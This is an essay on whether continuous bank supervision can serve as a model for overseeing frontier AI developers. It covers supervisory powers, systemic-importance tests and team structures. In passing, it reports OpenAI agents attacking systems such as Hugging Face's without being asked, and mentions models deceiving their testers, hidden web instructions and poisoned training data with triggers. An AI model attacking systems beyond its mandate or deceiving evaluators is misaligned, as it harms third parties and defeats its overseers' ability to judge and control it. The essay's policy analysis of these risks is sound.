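# Continuous bank supervision as a template for overseeing frontier AI developers

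## What bank supervision is and how it came to be proposed for AI

Bank supervision is the continuing oversight of individual banks by public officials who have standing rights to a bank's private information and discretion over how to act on it. In the United States, the Federal Reserve shares this work with two other federal agencies, the OCC (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) and the FDIC (Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation). The agencies assign each of the larger banks a dedicated team that follows it all year. Since 2025, researchers and, more recently, the head of an AI company have pointed to bank supervision as a model or precedent for overseeing frontier AI developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability.

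An ordinary regulator writes rules, collects reports, and investigates when it suspects a breach, but a bank supervisor can examine a bank without any such suspicion. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Peter Wills lists what bank supervisors may do: review internal documents and risk assessments, interview employees at all levels, evaluate new products before they reach the market, and require changes when they see a worrying pattern. For example, if a bank doubles its lending to property developers in one city within a year, its supervisors can read its risk committee's papers, ask the head of lending how she set the limits, and press the bank to lower them, even if it has broken no rule.

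### Information and discretion

Wills defines supervision by two elements, access to information and discretion. Officials can obtain non-public material without opening a formal investigation, and can observe meetings, question staff and ask for more data as they go. They also judge when and how to step in, with options ranging from informal advice, through a required change of practice or a delayed product launch, to formal enforcement. Wills thinks this combination suits industries in which the regulator is unsure what the risks are, because officials can learn about them before tightening oversight.

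Much of bank supervision happens in conversation. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, describes supervisors going back and forth with a bank over how it should follow the agencies' guidance. He also describes dedicated teams talking often with bank officials about matters that no statute or regulation addresses. Most of what supervisors tell a bank is not legally binding, but the bank usually complies.

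The reason lies in the legal powers behind the conversation, as the early history of the OCC shows. From 1863 the OCC chartered national banks and could put one into receivership for violating the terms Congress had set. Closing a bank over a modest breach would have cut off credit to its customers, so the OCC often held back. An examiner could still demand that a bank change imprudent conduct, even if it was lawful. If the bank refused, the OCC could enforce the demand only if the bank had also breached a statutory requirement and the Comptroller was willing to close it. Congress later added milder sanctions, such as cease-and-desist orders in 1966 and civil money penalties in 1978. Tarullo concludes that the statutes of the day have always determined how much discretion supervisors have.

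That reach is shrinking. In October 2026 the FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, defended a new rule that narrows what examiners may criticise at a bank and escalate towards enforcement, saying it was meant to focus oversight, not weaken it (Law360, *FDIC's Hill Says Supervision Rule Won't Tie Examiner Hands*, 2026). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants the agencies to drop their recent limits on supervisory criticism, worried that they will hamper oversight just as AI creates new risks for banks. Examiners can ask for changes before a bank breaks any rule, but that power is a policy choice, so anyone who wants to copy American bank supervision has to say which version they mean.

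### Supervision and its neighbours

Several other activities also go by the name of oversight, and proposals for AI often run them together with supervision.

| Activity | How it differs from supervision | Example from banking | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-making | Binds all firms of a kind and requires no close knowledge of any one of them | A minimum level of capital | California's SB 53, under which large developers must publish safety frameworks |
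| Financial audit | A private accounting firm checks a company's accounts against accounting standards | The yearly audit of a bank's accounts | The audit of a developer's accounts before it sells shares to the public |
| Product approval | An agency decides on one product or transaction, and its attention can end there | Consent to a merger or a new branch | A licence, if a law required one, to release a new model |
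| One-off model testing | Measures one model at one time | An independent check of the model a bank uses to predict loan defaults | A security firm's trial of an unreleased AI model |
| Law enforcement | Pursues a suspected breach of the law | A fine for failing to report suspicious transfers | A Federal Trade Commission case against a developer for deceiving customers |

Supervision overlaps with other kinds of oversight. Bank supervisors also rule on mergers and branch openings, and Tarullo notes that no sharp line has ever separated supervision from enforcement. Supervision is distinct because the same officials keep overseeing the firm between these events and can use what they learn from one in handling the next.

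For AI, the most instructive comparison is with one-off testing, which developers already undergo. *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), 凤凰网科技's Chinese summary of a report by the broadcaster CNBC, gives the views of Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at XBOW, a cybersecurity company whose team has tested unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers. Ziegler said that testing a model from outside can reveal whether it is able to carry out a dangerous task, but that judging whether the whole system is dangerous may require access to the model's instructions, tools and permissions, its safety controls, and logs of what it has tried to do. Even with that access, testers may miss a serious risk that appears only under a particular combination of conditions. In his view, testers can make sure a company knows the risks when it decides whether to release a model, but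 they cannot veto the release. A supervisor would routinely ask for the wider access and could keep asking after the release.

### Why governments supervise banks

Most industries do without officials of this kind. Banks have them for three connected reasons. The most familiar is that a bank's failure harms people who had no part in running it. Depositors may lose access to their money, borrowers lose a source of credit, and fear can spread to other banks. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank ranked only 16th and 29th among American banks at the end of 2022, yet when they failed in March 2023, the risk of contagion seemed so serious that the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC took extraordinary measures over a single weekend. Public protection also weakens the incentive to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insured depositors have little reason to ask what the bank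 does with their money, and shareholders collect the gains from a risky bet without bearing all of the losses.

Banks are also hard to assess from outside. The value of a loan depends on whether the borrower will repay, and the bank knows far more about that than anyone reading its published accounts. Tarullo points out that regulators can measure a factory's emissions directly but not the risk of failure that bank rules try to limit, so those rules rely on proxies, such as how much capital a bank has to absorb losses and how easily it could raise cash. A bank can satisfy these proxies while its risk grows, whether or not it intends to. Finding such cases requires access to the bank's internal information and someone with the judgement to interpret it. Tarullo regards this as the most distinctive part of a supervisor's job, beyond checking that the bank obeys the rules.

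The remaining reason is speed. Some lines of bank business can grow very quickly, and an agency that has to draft a rule, publish it for comment and wait for it to take effect may act too late to prevent damage. A supervisor who already knows the bank can raise the matter the same week.

Congress has never said how safe a bank should be. A bank that took no risk would hold only government bonds and make no loans, so the goal cannot be perfect safety. For most of the history of supervision, examiners had to decide for themselves how much risk was acceptable. Today, detailed capital and liquidity rules settle much of that question. Tarullo wants supervisors to defend the balance those rules strike between lending and risk, which still leaves them much to judge case by case.

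### How the idea reached AI

Wills made the case for supervising AI developers at length in March 2025, in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*. Because supervision gives public servants real power, at times with little accountability, he would allow it only where no other approach to regulation can reach the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of official discretion, and supervision could succeed. He argues that supervising developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta meets this test. He reasons that the technology changes too quickly for fixed rules, and that its gravest risks are still speculative, which makes it unwise either to ignore them or to legislate against them in detail.

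Under his scheme, a statute would bar companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports on the company's activities, safety measures and test results, then ask for more information if something concerned them, and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might do little more than spread good safety practices among developers. If serious risks emerged, they could delay a release, require modifications or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. They would also learn about unannounced models that a company uses internally, which an approval regime tied to public releases would miss.

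Proposals for AI oversight also borrowed from other parts of finance. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations reported in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the AI industry and the administration might soon converge on a regulator modelled on FINRA, a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. Two months later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, brought the comparison with bank supervisors to a much wider public.

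In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work could keep up. He argued that this was needed because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. As a first step, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei wrote that this "has precedent in the banking industry", where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. He committed Anthropic to the step at once and called on governments to require it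 of the other frontier companies.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models, now had much the same access inside the company as its own staff. Anthropic reasoned that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the material would help malicious actors or competitors, but that it could let outsiders see the material and report their conclusions. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks.

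Specialists objected to Amodei's comparison almost immediately. Julie Andersen Hill, a scholar of banking law and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, pointed out in the CNBC report that government examiners can order a bank to stop a line of business, restrict its growth, force out managers or even close it. Amodei's evaluators could investigate and report. Hill thought they would resemble an internal compliance department if the company also chose them, controlled what they saw and could disregard their findings. Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) argues that bank supervisors are present only because the government requires them, and that such monitoring fails without the threat of heavy fines. It instead draws a comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

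Karpf's point about compulsion is the weaker one, since Amodei did ask governments to make embedded evaluators mandatory. Hill's is more fundamental, because the September plan provides most of the information that Wills's definition calls for but almost none of the discretion to act. A law that required every developer to admit evaluators would not give evaluators the power to stop anything, unless it also granted that power to them or to an agency that read their reports.

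The banking comparison has therefore been used for two different proposals. Wills wants public servants with statutory powers, while Amodei's September plan relies on private evaluators. Victor Frimpong of SBS Swiss Business School treats the choice between direct, delegated and hybrid oversight as separate from the question of what obligations the law should impose. His study, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frimpong on Supervising Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compares five established regimes, including Swiss money-laundering supervision and self-regulation in India's securities markets, but not bank supervision for safety and soundness. In November, Amodei moved some way towards a public regime in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation covering risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself,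 and the general pace of development.

### The argument for the transfer

The case for overseeing frontier developers as governments oversee the largest banks rests on four premises:

1. Frontier AI developers share the traits that justify close supervision of large banks.
2. Close supervision makes banks safer.
3. The things that supervision depends on, namely expert teams, inside information, legal powers and usable measures of risk, can exist for AI.
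4. Governments can contain the costs of supervision: capture (oversight bent toward the interests of the overseen firms), secrecy and arbitrary decisions.

The following sections test each premise. A reader could accept all four and still prefer another remedy, such as stricter liability for harm, believing it would work as well with less official discretion. Wills's standard is more demanding, because he would permit supervision only if nothing else could do the job.

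## Whether frontier AI developers resemble systemically important banks

Governments reserve their closest oversight, including dedicated supervisory teams, for banks whose failure would seriously damage the wider financial system. Regulators call these systemically important banks. The first premise of the case for supervising frontier AI developers in the same way is that they share the traits that justify this treatment. Testing that premise requires looking at what authorities measure when they designate a bank as systemically important, and why they watch such banks more closely than other firms.

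### How authorities single out a bank

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, through which central banks and supervisors agree on common standards, sets the international method for identifying systemically important banks. Its *Global systemically important banks* scores a bank's importance in five categories, each worth 20% of the total.

| Category | What it captures | Indicators and their weights |
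|---|---|---|
| Size | How large a share of banking would be disrupted | Total exposures (20%) |
| Cross-border activity | How far the damage would spread abroad | Claims on other countries (10%), liabilities to them (10%) |
| Interconnectedness | How many other institutions would suffer | Assets within the financial system, liabilities within it, securities outstanding (6.67% each) |
| Substitutability | How hard it would be for customers to find another provider | Assets held in custody, payments (6.67% each); securities underwritten, trading volume (3.33% each) |
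| Complexity | How slow and costly it would be to wind the bank down | Privately traded derivatives, assets with no observable market price, securities held for trading or sale (6.67% each) |

The Committee scores a bank on each indicator by dividing the bank's amount by the total for a sample that includes the world's 75 largest banks, then multiplying by 10,000. A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size. The overall score is the average of the five category scores. If the same bank scored 200 for cross-border activity, 150 for interconnectedness, 100 for substitutability and 50 for complexity, its overall score would be 160, above the cutoff of 130. Higher scores put a bank into a higher "bucket", where it must hold more capital. Officials can add a bank that scores below the cutoff, but only in rare cases and with documented evidence.

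The Basel Committee's score for global systemically important banks reflects how much damage a bank's failure would do. The Committee deliberately left out how likely the bank is to fail, so a very large, cautious bank scores higher than a reckless mid-sized one. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, which failed in 2023, was never on the global list.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, publishes that list each year. In November 2026 it named 29 banks, the same ones as in 2025. According to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), JPMorgan Chase was the only bank in the highest bucket in use, and changes in complexity affected banks' scores most. The FSB (2025) gave much the same explanation for the previous year's moves between buckets. Eight of the 29 are American: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan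 Chase, Morgan Stanley, State Street and Wells Fargo. The Federal Reserve supervises them through its program for global systemically important banks (GSIBs).

The European Central Bank (ECB) uses simpler thresholds to decide which banks in the euro area's supervisory system it will supervise itself. A bank qualifies if its total assets exceed €30 billion, or exceed both €5 billion and 20% of its home country's GDP, according to the ECB's *Assessing the significance of banks*. The three most significant banks in each country also qualify. Banco de España's *The banks supervised by the ECB under the SSM* explains that a bank with subsidiaries in more than one participating country also qualifies if its cross-border assets or liabilities exceed 20% of the total.

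The ECB can also leave a bank that meets the criteria with the national supervisor, or directly supervise one that meets none of them, for example because it expects the bank to grow quickly. It chose to supervise the European holding company of Revolut, an app-based bank, when the company met none of the criteria. The ECB's *Significance Assessment* (2025) records that Revolut's Lithuanian-based group later qualified because its assets had passed the GDP threshold. At the start of 2026 the ECB directly supervised 112 banks and left 2,139 smaller ones to national authorities. The ECB's *List of supervised banks* has since put the number under direct supervision at 110.

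### Five conditions for close supervision

In the United States, year-round supervision by staff assigned to a single firm exists in its full form mainly in banking and nuclear power. Five conditions could explain why governments pay for it there. The firms can game fixed rules, outsiders find them hard to understand, and their safety can deteriorate quickly. An accident would also do enough damage to justify the expense, and there are few enough firms that governments can afford to supervise them this way.

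A bank can satisfy fixed rules while its risk grows, and this becomes easier the more predictable its reports are. AI developers have a motive to do the same because so much money is at stake. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that a legal threshold based on computing power would tempt companies to keep their models just below it by exploiting doubts about what counts as training. Banks have a long history of gaming their rules, but AI developers have had few binding rules to game, so the case that they meet this condition rests more on their incentives than on their past behavior.

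Complexity describes AI developers at least as well as it describes banks. A large bank is opaque mainly because outsiders lack its information, and a supervisor with access can close much of that gap. But an AI developer's own researchers do not fully understand how their models work, and there is no agreed measure of how safe a model is. Even with full access, officials would understand a model only as well as the company does, which may not be enough to tell whether the model is dangerous.

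Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast how quickly risks can change at banks and drug companies. A medicine does not usually become riskier because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so an agency can concentrate on approving the product. At a bank, a lapse in internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. AI developers are more like banks, because they change models they have already released and attackers keep finding new ways around the safeguards. Some of the most serious risks may also arise before any release, when a company uses a new model internally to help build the next one. AI may even change too fast for bank-style supervision, since bank examiners work to an annual plan.

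Banking crises have happened many times, and governments know roughly what they cost. The catastrophes people fear from AI, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, are still forecasts. AI developers therefore meet the condition on stakes only if one gives real weight to harms that have not yet occurred, though a government that waited for the first catastrophe would act too late.

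Frontier AI developers are currently few enough to supervise continuously. Ball and Ramakrishnan count between five and ten in the United States, about as many as there are banks in the GSIB program. The ECB supervises 110 banks, which suggests that an agency could handle many more developers. The number could become a problem if highly capable models became cheap enough for hundreds of companies to train.

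Even if AI developers matched banks perfectly on all five conditions, the argument would still have a gap, because governments' reasons for supervising banks closely may not be good ones. Congress created national banks and the OCC during the Civil War, partly to widen the market for government bonds. Federal deposit insurance, now a standard justification for supervision, came 70 years later. Part of the regime may exist because of political history and public anger after each crisis. If AI developers closely resemble banks, the case for supervising them is as strong as the case for supervising banks, which depends on the second premise, that supervision makes banks safer.

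### The charter bargain

A bank receives valuable benefits in exchange for submitting to supervision. Its charter, or banking licence, allows it to take deposits from the public. Deposit insurance makes customers willing to leave their money there, and the central bank will lend to it against good collateral when it runs short of cash. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley sought these benefits in September 2008, at the height of the financial crisis, when they chose to become bank holding companies. This put them under Federal Reserve supervision and secured their access to its lending.

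AI developers have no such bargain. They need no charter to train a model, and no public fund insures their customers or lends to them in an emergency. Wills would instead rely on his proposed ban on large training runs without supervision.

Banking law also begins with a prohibition, since a company may not take deposits without a charter. But banks receive benefits beyond permission to operate, which gives them a reason to defend the system as a whole. Developers would see mostly burdens, so they would have more reason to fight the law in Congress and the courts, or to move training abroad. A government could reduce this resistance by offering something in return, such as limits on liability, but those limits would weaken another incentive to be careful.

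The bargain also partly justifies supervising banks, because a public that guarantees deposits has an obvious claim to see what banks do with them. For AI, the claim has to rest on the harm a developer might do to other people. That can be enough, as it is for nuclear power, where operators need a licence for each site and face continuous inspection because an accident could harm people nearby. Without such a bargain, supervision of AI would be harder to enact and sustain, but the potential harm would still be a reason for it.

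### How banks and AI developers cause harm

Bank supervision guards mainly against the failure of the bank itself. The Federal Reserve says its GSIB program focuses on the soundness and resilience of each bank, and on reducing the damage that the bank's failure or weaknesses could do. An AI developer can cause harm even when it is financially sound. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, for example, came from the agents' behaviour, not from financial trouble at OpenAI.

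Bank supervisors can usually rely to some extent on shareholders' self-interest, because shareholders lose their investment if the bank collapses. Supervisors of frontier AI developers could rely on self-interest less. A developer that releases a dangerous model may earn a great deal from it while people outside the company bear most of the damage, although lawsuits and a ruined reputation would still hurt the developer.

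Some of the harm AI could do resembles a bank failure. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe an AI system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies use, and that handles billions of dollars of commerce a day. An attacker might hide instructions in web pages that the system reads, or plant training data that makes it malfunction when it later receives a certain signal. Systems across the economy could then go wrong at once, even if the model were not especially capable of causing catastrophes. The Basel categories fit this case quite well, because the damage would grow with the number of users, their connections to one another and the difficulty of switching to another supplier.

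The categories fit much less well where the danger comes from what the model can do. A developer might fail to notice that a model is deceiving its testers, or let a spy steal the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. The harm in such cases need not depend on how many customers the developer has.

Banking and AI also differ in what officials can do once things have gone wrong. Since the financial crisis, the largest American banks have had to write resolution plans showing how they could go through bankruptcy without bringing down the financial system. The plans cover steps such as selling assets quickly, finding backup funding and obtaining consents from foreign regulators. The law firm Moore & Van Allen reports that in May 2026 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC found no new shortcomings in the latest plans of the eight largest banks, the first round without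 such a finding. The next full plans are due in 2027.

Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, doubts these plans. He abstained when the FDIC's board voted on the May feedback, and argued that the real failure of such a bank would probably differ greatly from any plan written in advance. His doubt is reasonable, since none of the eight banks has ever had to use its plan. Still, a failed bank mostly leaves behind financial claims, and officials can sell its assets, move its customers to another bank and decide who takes the losses.

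Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model on their own machines, and no authority can recall every copy. The same is true of stolen weights. A model that customers reach only through the developer's servers is easier to control, because the company can switch it off. An AI supervisor would therefore have to do most of its work before weights were published, and treat the security of weights as seriously as a bank supervisor treats solvency.

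A resolution plan for a developer would still have some use. If the company went bankrupt, its creditors might want to sell its most capable model to the highest bidder. A plan could settle in advance who may hold the weights and who pays the security staff in the meantime. Unlike a bank's plan, it would address a narrow danger rather than the central one.

### Regulating the company, the model or the use

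The harm an AI developer could cause does not necessarily depend on its importance to the economy, so a law cannot simply use the Basel score to decide which developers to supervise. The main alternatives are the computing power used in training, spending on research, and revenue.

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, has been the usual choice. Wills suggests it as a natural starting point for defining the scope of supervision. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied above 10^26 calculations, and an amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out how quickly this approach became outdated. At about the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by reasoning for longer before responding. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading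 models in coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

Compute is also hard to count. A company may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a failed run from an earlier point, or build a model that keeps learning after release. In each case, a law has to specify which calculations count toward the total. Lawmakers could instead refer directly to dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would give companies a reason not to look for those properties.

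They propose regulating the company instead. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to do so in the current one. A covered company would answer for all its risky activities, including how it protects trade secrets, screens staff and uses its models internally. Officials would not have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. A developer could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but banking law already has tests for common control, and the Basel Committee scores a banking group as a whole. With so few companies near the frontier, this would also be hard to hide.

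Others would regulate how customers use AI but not how developers build it. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, their main argument is that this leaves developers free to experiment. They can add that harm depends on the setting. The same model may help one firm draft a job advertisement and another refuse mortgages, and the agencies that oversee employment and lending already understand those harms. A spending threshold also measures a company's budget rather than its conduct, so it would burden a careful large developer while exempting a careless small one and anyone who downloads a powerful model and misuses it.

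Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the traits they worry about most, such as deception, form during training and are hard for customers to detect. They add that rules on use can be the heavier burden. Texas's HB 1709, a bill under consideration until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems with a material effect on services or employment. Read literally, the bill might have required an employer to write an assessment before advertising a job on social media.

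Ball and Ramakrishnan's answer works for dangers that arise inside the developer, where theft or sabotage can do harm before there is any customer to regulate. It does not answer the objection about powerful models spreading beyond the frontier companies. They concede that supervising the leaders might be inadequate if that happens, and write of the remaining risks that "we do not have any very good answer". Supervision of a few companies would need to be combined with rules on how models are used.

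All of these triggers also apply only within national borders. Banking has a partial remedy because countries with very different governments have accepted a common scoring method and a common minimum of extra capital. Five of the 29 banks on the resulting global list are Chinese. A bank also generally needs local permission to take deposits in another country, whereas an AI developer can publish its weights online for people abroad to download without opening an office there. No international body yet has the Basel Committee's role for AI. Supervision by one country would do most good if dangerous abilities appeared first at companies within its jurisdiction, since others would then have time to prepare before foreign or openly published models caught up.

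### A laboratory with no customers

The tests produce different results for a hypothetical laboratory that has 80 employees and raises $2 billion from investors, but has no customers or revenue. It trains a single model, more capable than anything its larger rivals have, and keeps it in-house.

| Test | Would it cover the laboratory? |
|---|---|
| A score modelled on the Basel method | No: almost nobody outside depends on the company |
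| The ECB's threshold of €30 billion in assets | No |
| A minimum revenue | No |
| Training compute above 10^26 calculations | Only if the laboratory needed a run that large |
| More than $1 billion of research spending in a year, past or planned | Yes if it spends the money within a year, no if it spreads it evenly over three |
| Discretion to designate a company, like the ECB's power to take over a bank | Yes, provided officials know about the model |

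Tests designed for banks measure how much the rest of the economy relies on a firm, so they would miss a laboratory that has trained a frontier model but has few customers. A revenue test would miss it too, because a laboratory with few customers may earn little. California's SB 53 counts a company as a large frontier developer only if it has trained a model above the compute threshold and earns more than $500 million a year, so a laboratory with less revenue would escape the duties reserved for large developers.

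Compute and spending come closer because they measure the resources a developer must put into a model before it has anything to sell. A statute could apply to a company that passes either threshold, an option Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open. That would cover a laboratory that trained a huge model cheaply, as well as one that spent heavily on a smaller model. It would still miss a developer whose much more efficient method kept it below both thresholds. The most useful precedent for that case is the ECB's decision to supervise Revolut before the bank met the ordinary criteria.

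The ECB could do so because it already knew about Revolut. Every bank needs a licence, so even the 2,139 smaller banks outside the ECB's direct supervision appear on its list. There is no comparable register of AI laboratories. A power to designate companies early would need one, perhaps created by requiring developers to notify the government of training runs well below the threshold for full supervision, or by requiring cloud companies to report unusually large orders for computing power.

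## Dedicated supervisory teams and where they sit

A large bank has a dedicated supervisory team, while other officials compare the bank with its peers and check the team's judgement. Whether supervision could work for AI depends partly on whether a government could set up a similar arrangement for a developer.

### The parts of the GSIB program

In 2010, the Federal Reserve created its program for the largest firms, after the financial crisis exposed weaknesses in how it supervised them. It named the program LISCC after the Large Institution Supervision Coordinating Committee at its head. The Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Operating Manual* (2025) still uses that name. In January 2026, the Federal Reserve was revising its manuals to reflect its new supervisory principles and the program's change of name to "GSIB".

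Each of the eight banks has a dedicated supervisory team, with a lead, usually two deputies, and members who know the bank's strategy, risks and management in depth. The team manages the relationship with the bank. Its leaders sign and send the letters that report an examination's results, even when someone from outside the team ran the examination. The lead reports to a senior officer at the Reserve Bank (Boston, New York, Richmond or San Francisco) for the district where the bank is headquartered.

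Five specialist programs work across all eight banks.

| Program | What its staff look at |
|---|---|
| Capital | Whether a bank plans well for losses and holds enough capital to absorb them |
| Liquidity | Whether a bank could keep meeting its payments under stress, including through the staff's own calculations |
| Governance and controls | The board, the managers of each business, risk management, internal audit and cybersecurity |
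| Recovery and resolution | Whether a bank could recover from severe stress, or fail without threatening the financial system |
| Monitoring and analysis | New risks that may affect several banks; it does not rate banks or issue findings |

An operating committee sets priorities, approves the yearly examination plan and recommends ratings. Its members are senior officers from several Reserve Banks and the Board of Governors in Washington. According to the Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Office of the Operating Committee Operating Manual* (2025), the committee typically holds a 45-minute call with the heads of the dedicated teams twice a month and meets for two days about four times a year. The coordinating committee above it advises the Board's director of supervision but makes no decisions.

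Most of these staff and committees have a role in a liquidity rating. A specialist from the liquidity program who covers a single bank drafts the proposal. The program's steering committee and the heads of the dedicated teams comment on it, the operating committee reviews it, and the operating committee's chair approves the result. The dedicated team then presents the rating to the bank's board of directors.

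### What each part corrects

Suppose a bank assumes that its business customers would withdraw 15% of their deposits in a crisis, while the other seven banks assume about 30%. The dedicated team has discussed the figure with the bank for years and may now regard it as normal. A liquidity specialist who has seen all eight models would question it. The team might reply that most of these customers use their accounts to pay wages and could not easily move them. But it might also know that the bank has just bought a business whose customers are much less loyal. Either the specialist or the team could misjudge the figure without the other's knowledge.

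The operating committee guards against two teams giving different ratings to banks with the same weakness. The monitoring and analysis staff look for risks that the other programs are not yet examining, and can investigate a hunch without having to build a case against any one bank.

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises most of these firms, brought its risk specialists closer to its bank teams. The specialists used to move from firm to firm as projects required. In 2011, a reorganisation attached many of them to one firm for the long term, and they reported to both the head of the supervisory team for that firm and the head of their own risk department. The share of risk staff who spent at least two-thirds of their time on a single firm rose from under 5% to over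 30%.

All this reviewing can also weaken a concern that an examiner thinks is serious, because colleagues may soften it at each stage until little of it remains. The manual therefore has a procedure for what it calls divergent views. Examiners record their own conclusions in writing, and the examiner in charge must document significant disagreements for the meeting that settles the findings. An examiner who still feels ignored can raise the matter at that meeting, take it to the program's leaders, submit a form or go to an independent contact. This ensures that a record exists, but the examiner has to be willing to contradict senior colleagues and can still be overruled.

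Review also takes time. The manual allows 60 days from the end of an examination's on-site period for the letter to reach the bank, and warns that more reviewers can make that deadline harder to meet.

The balance between the parts shifted in 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* describes a move from large annual horizontal examinations, which ask the same question at many firms at once, to smaller reviews of selected firms. Its examiners also rely more on work by the OCC and the FDIC. The Federal Reserve expects these changes to remove duplication and focus attention on the greatest risks. Smaller reviews also give specialists fewer firms to compare, which is a loss if specialists are meant to notice when one bank is out of line with the others.

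### How many people

In 2014 the New York Fed's teams for the largest firms each had 8 to 21 full-time-equivalent staff, with an average of 12. Risk specialists added 2 to 18 more per firm, with an average of 9, so a typical firm had about 21 Federal Reserve staff supervising it. These firms included some insurers and foreign banks because the program was broader then.

Other agencies had their own examiners at the same banks. The OCC (2013) commissioned a review from current and former supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore, led by a former IMF official. The reviewers found that the number of dedicated examiners per bank in G20 countries ranged from fewer than 10 to more than 100. The highest numbers were at some American banks, counting staff from the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC together. The reviewers saw no evidence that, above some minimum, supervision became more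 effective in proportion to the number of examiners.

In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told staff that the Fed's supervision division in Washington would shrink from nearly 500 positions to about 350 by the end of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025). Michael Barr, a Fed governor, objected that the cuts would make it harder for supervisors to respond to risks quickly and forcefully, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025).

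The announced cuts fall on the division that supplies the chair of the operating committee. They do not directly shrink the dedicated teams, because the leads of those teams work for the regional Reserve Banks. The cuts are therefore more likely to weaken coordination in the GSIB program and slow the review of the teams' conclusions.

### Joint supervisory teams in Europe

The ECB gives each bank it directly supervises a joint supervisory team, made up of ECB staff and staff from the national authorities of the countries where the bank operates. A coordinator at the ECB leads the team for three to five years. The coordinator oversees a group of experts, as well as sub-coordinators from the national authorities. The ECB sets the team's size according to the bank's size, business model and risks. In 2018 the team for a smaller bank with no foreign subsidiaries might have had only a few members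 from each authority, while the team for a large international group could have well over 50.

The coordinator is usually not from the bank's home country. National supervisors know the local market, law and language, but they may be reluctant to weaken a bank their government regards as a national champion. Putting an outsider in charge reduces that risk while still letting the ECB use the national supervisors' knowledge.

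The ECB also separates everyday supervision from on-site inspection more than the Federal Reserve does, whose dedicated teams run many examinations of their own banks. A separate mission carries out each European inspection. Its head cooperates with the supervisory team's coordinator but acts independently, so the team's opinion of the bank is tested by people who did not form it. But according to the ECB, staff of national authorities led 90% of the missions in 2017, mostly at banks in their own countries, so inspectors could bring back the local loyalties that a foreign coordinator is supposed to offset.

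European lawmakers have since used joint teams outside ordinary bank supervision. The European Union (2024) adopted a law giving such teams to its new anti-money-laundering authority. A year later, it adopted rules for staffing joint teams that examine technology companies supplying the financial sector (European Union, 2025). The second case is the closer precedent for AI because officials from several authorities work together to examine technology companies. But those teams examine a supplier because banks depend on it, and would have no reason to ask whether a new model could help someone build a weapon.

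### Dedication and residence

A dedicated examiner works mainly on one firm, while a resident examiner has a desk there. An agency can have a dedicated team that rarely enters the bank, but people often treat the two as the same, and Anthropic's comparison of METR's evaluators with resident bank examiners encourages this.

The OCC has long preferred to place its supervisors inside banks, and in 2006 it had teams working full-time in the 22 largest national banks. The New York Fed's teams for the largest firms also used to have offices in the firms they supervised. They spent roughly 90% of their hours there in the decade before 2014, but only about 55% by 2014. Eisenbach and his co-authors attribute the change partly to better technology, which let supervisors reach a firm's internal systems from elsewhere. Working together at the New York Fed also made it easier for supervisors to share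 information and keep their independence, they write. The teams remained dedicated to their firms as they moved.

The 2013 review recommended that the OCC do much the same. The reviewers accepted that working inside a bank gave examiners easy access to its managers and information systems, but found that it cut them off from colleagues at other banks. Shared offices would let specialists divide their time among several banks and make the OCC look more independent. The reviewers made an exception for places where the OCC had too few other staff to fill an office.

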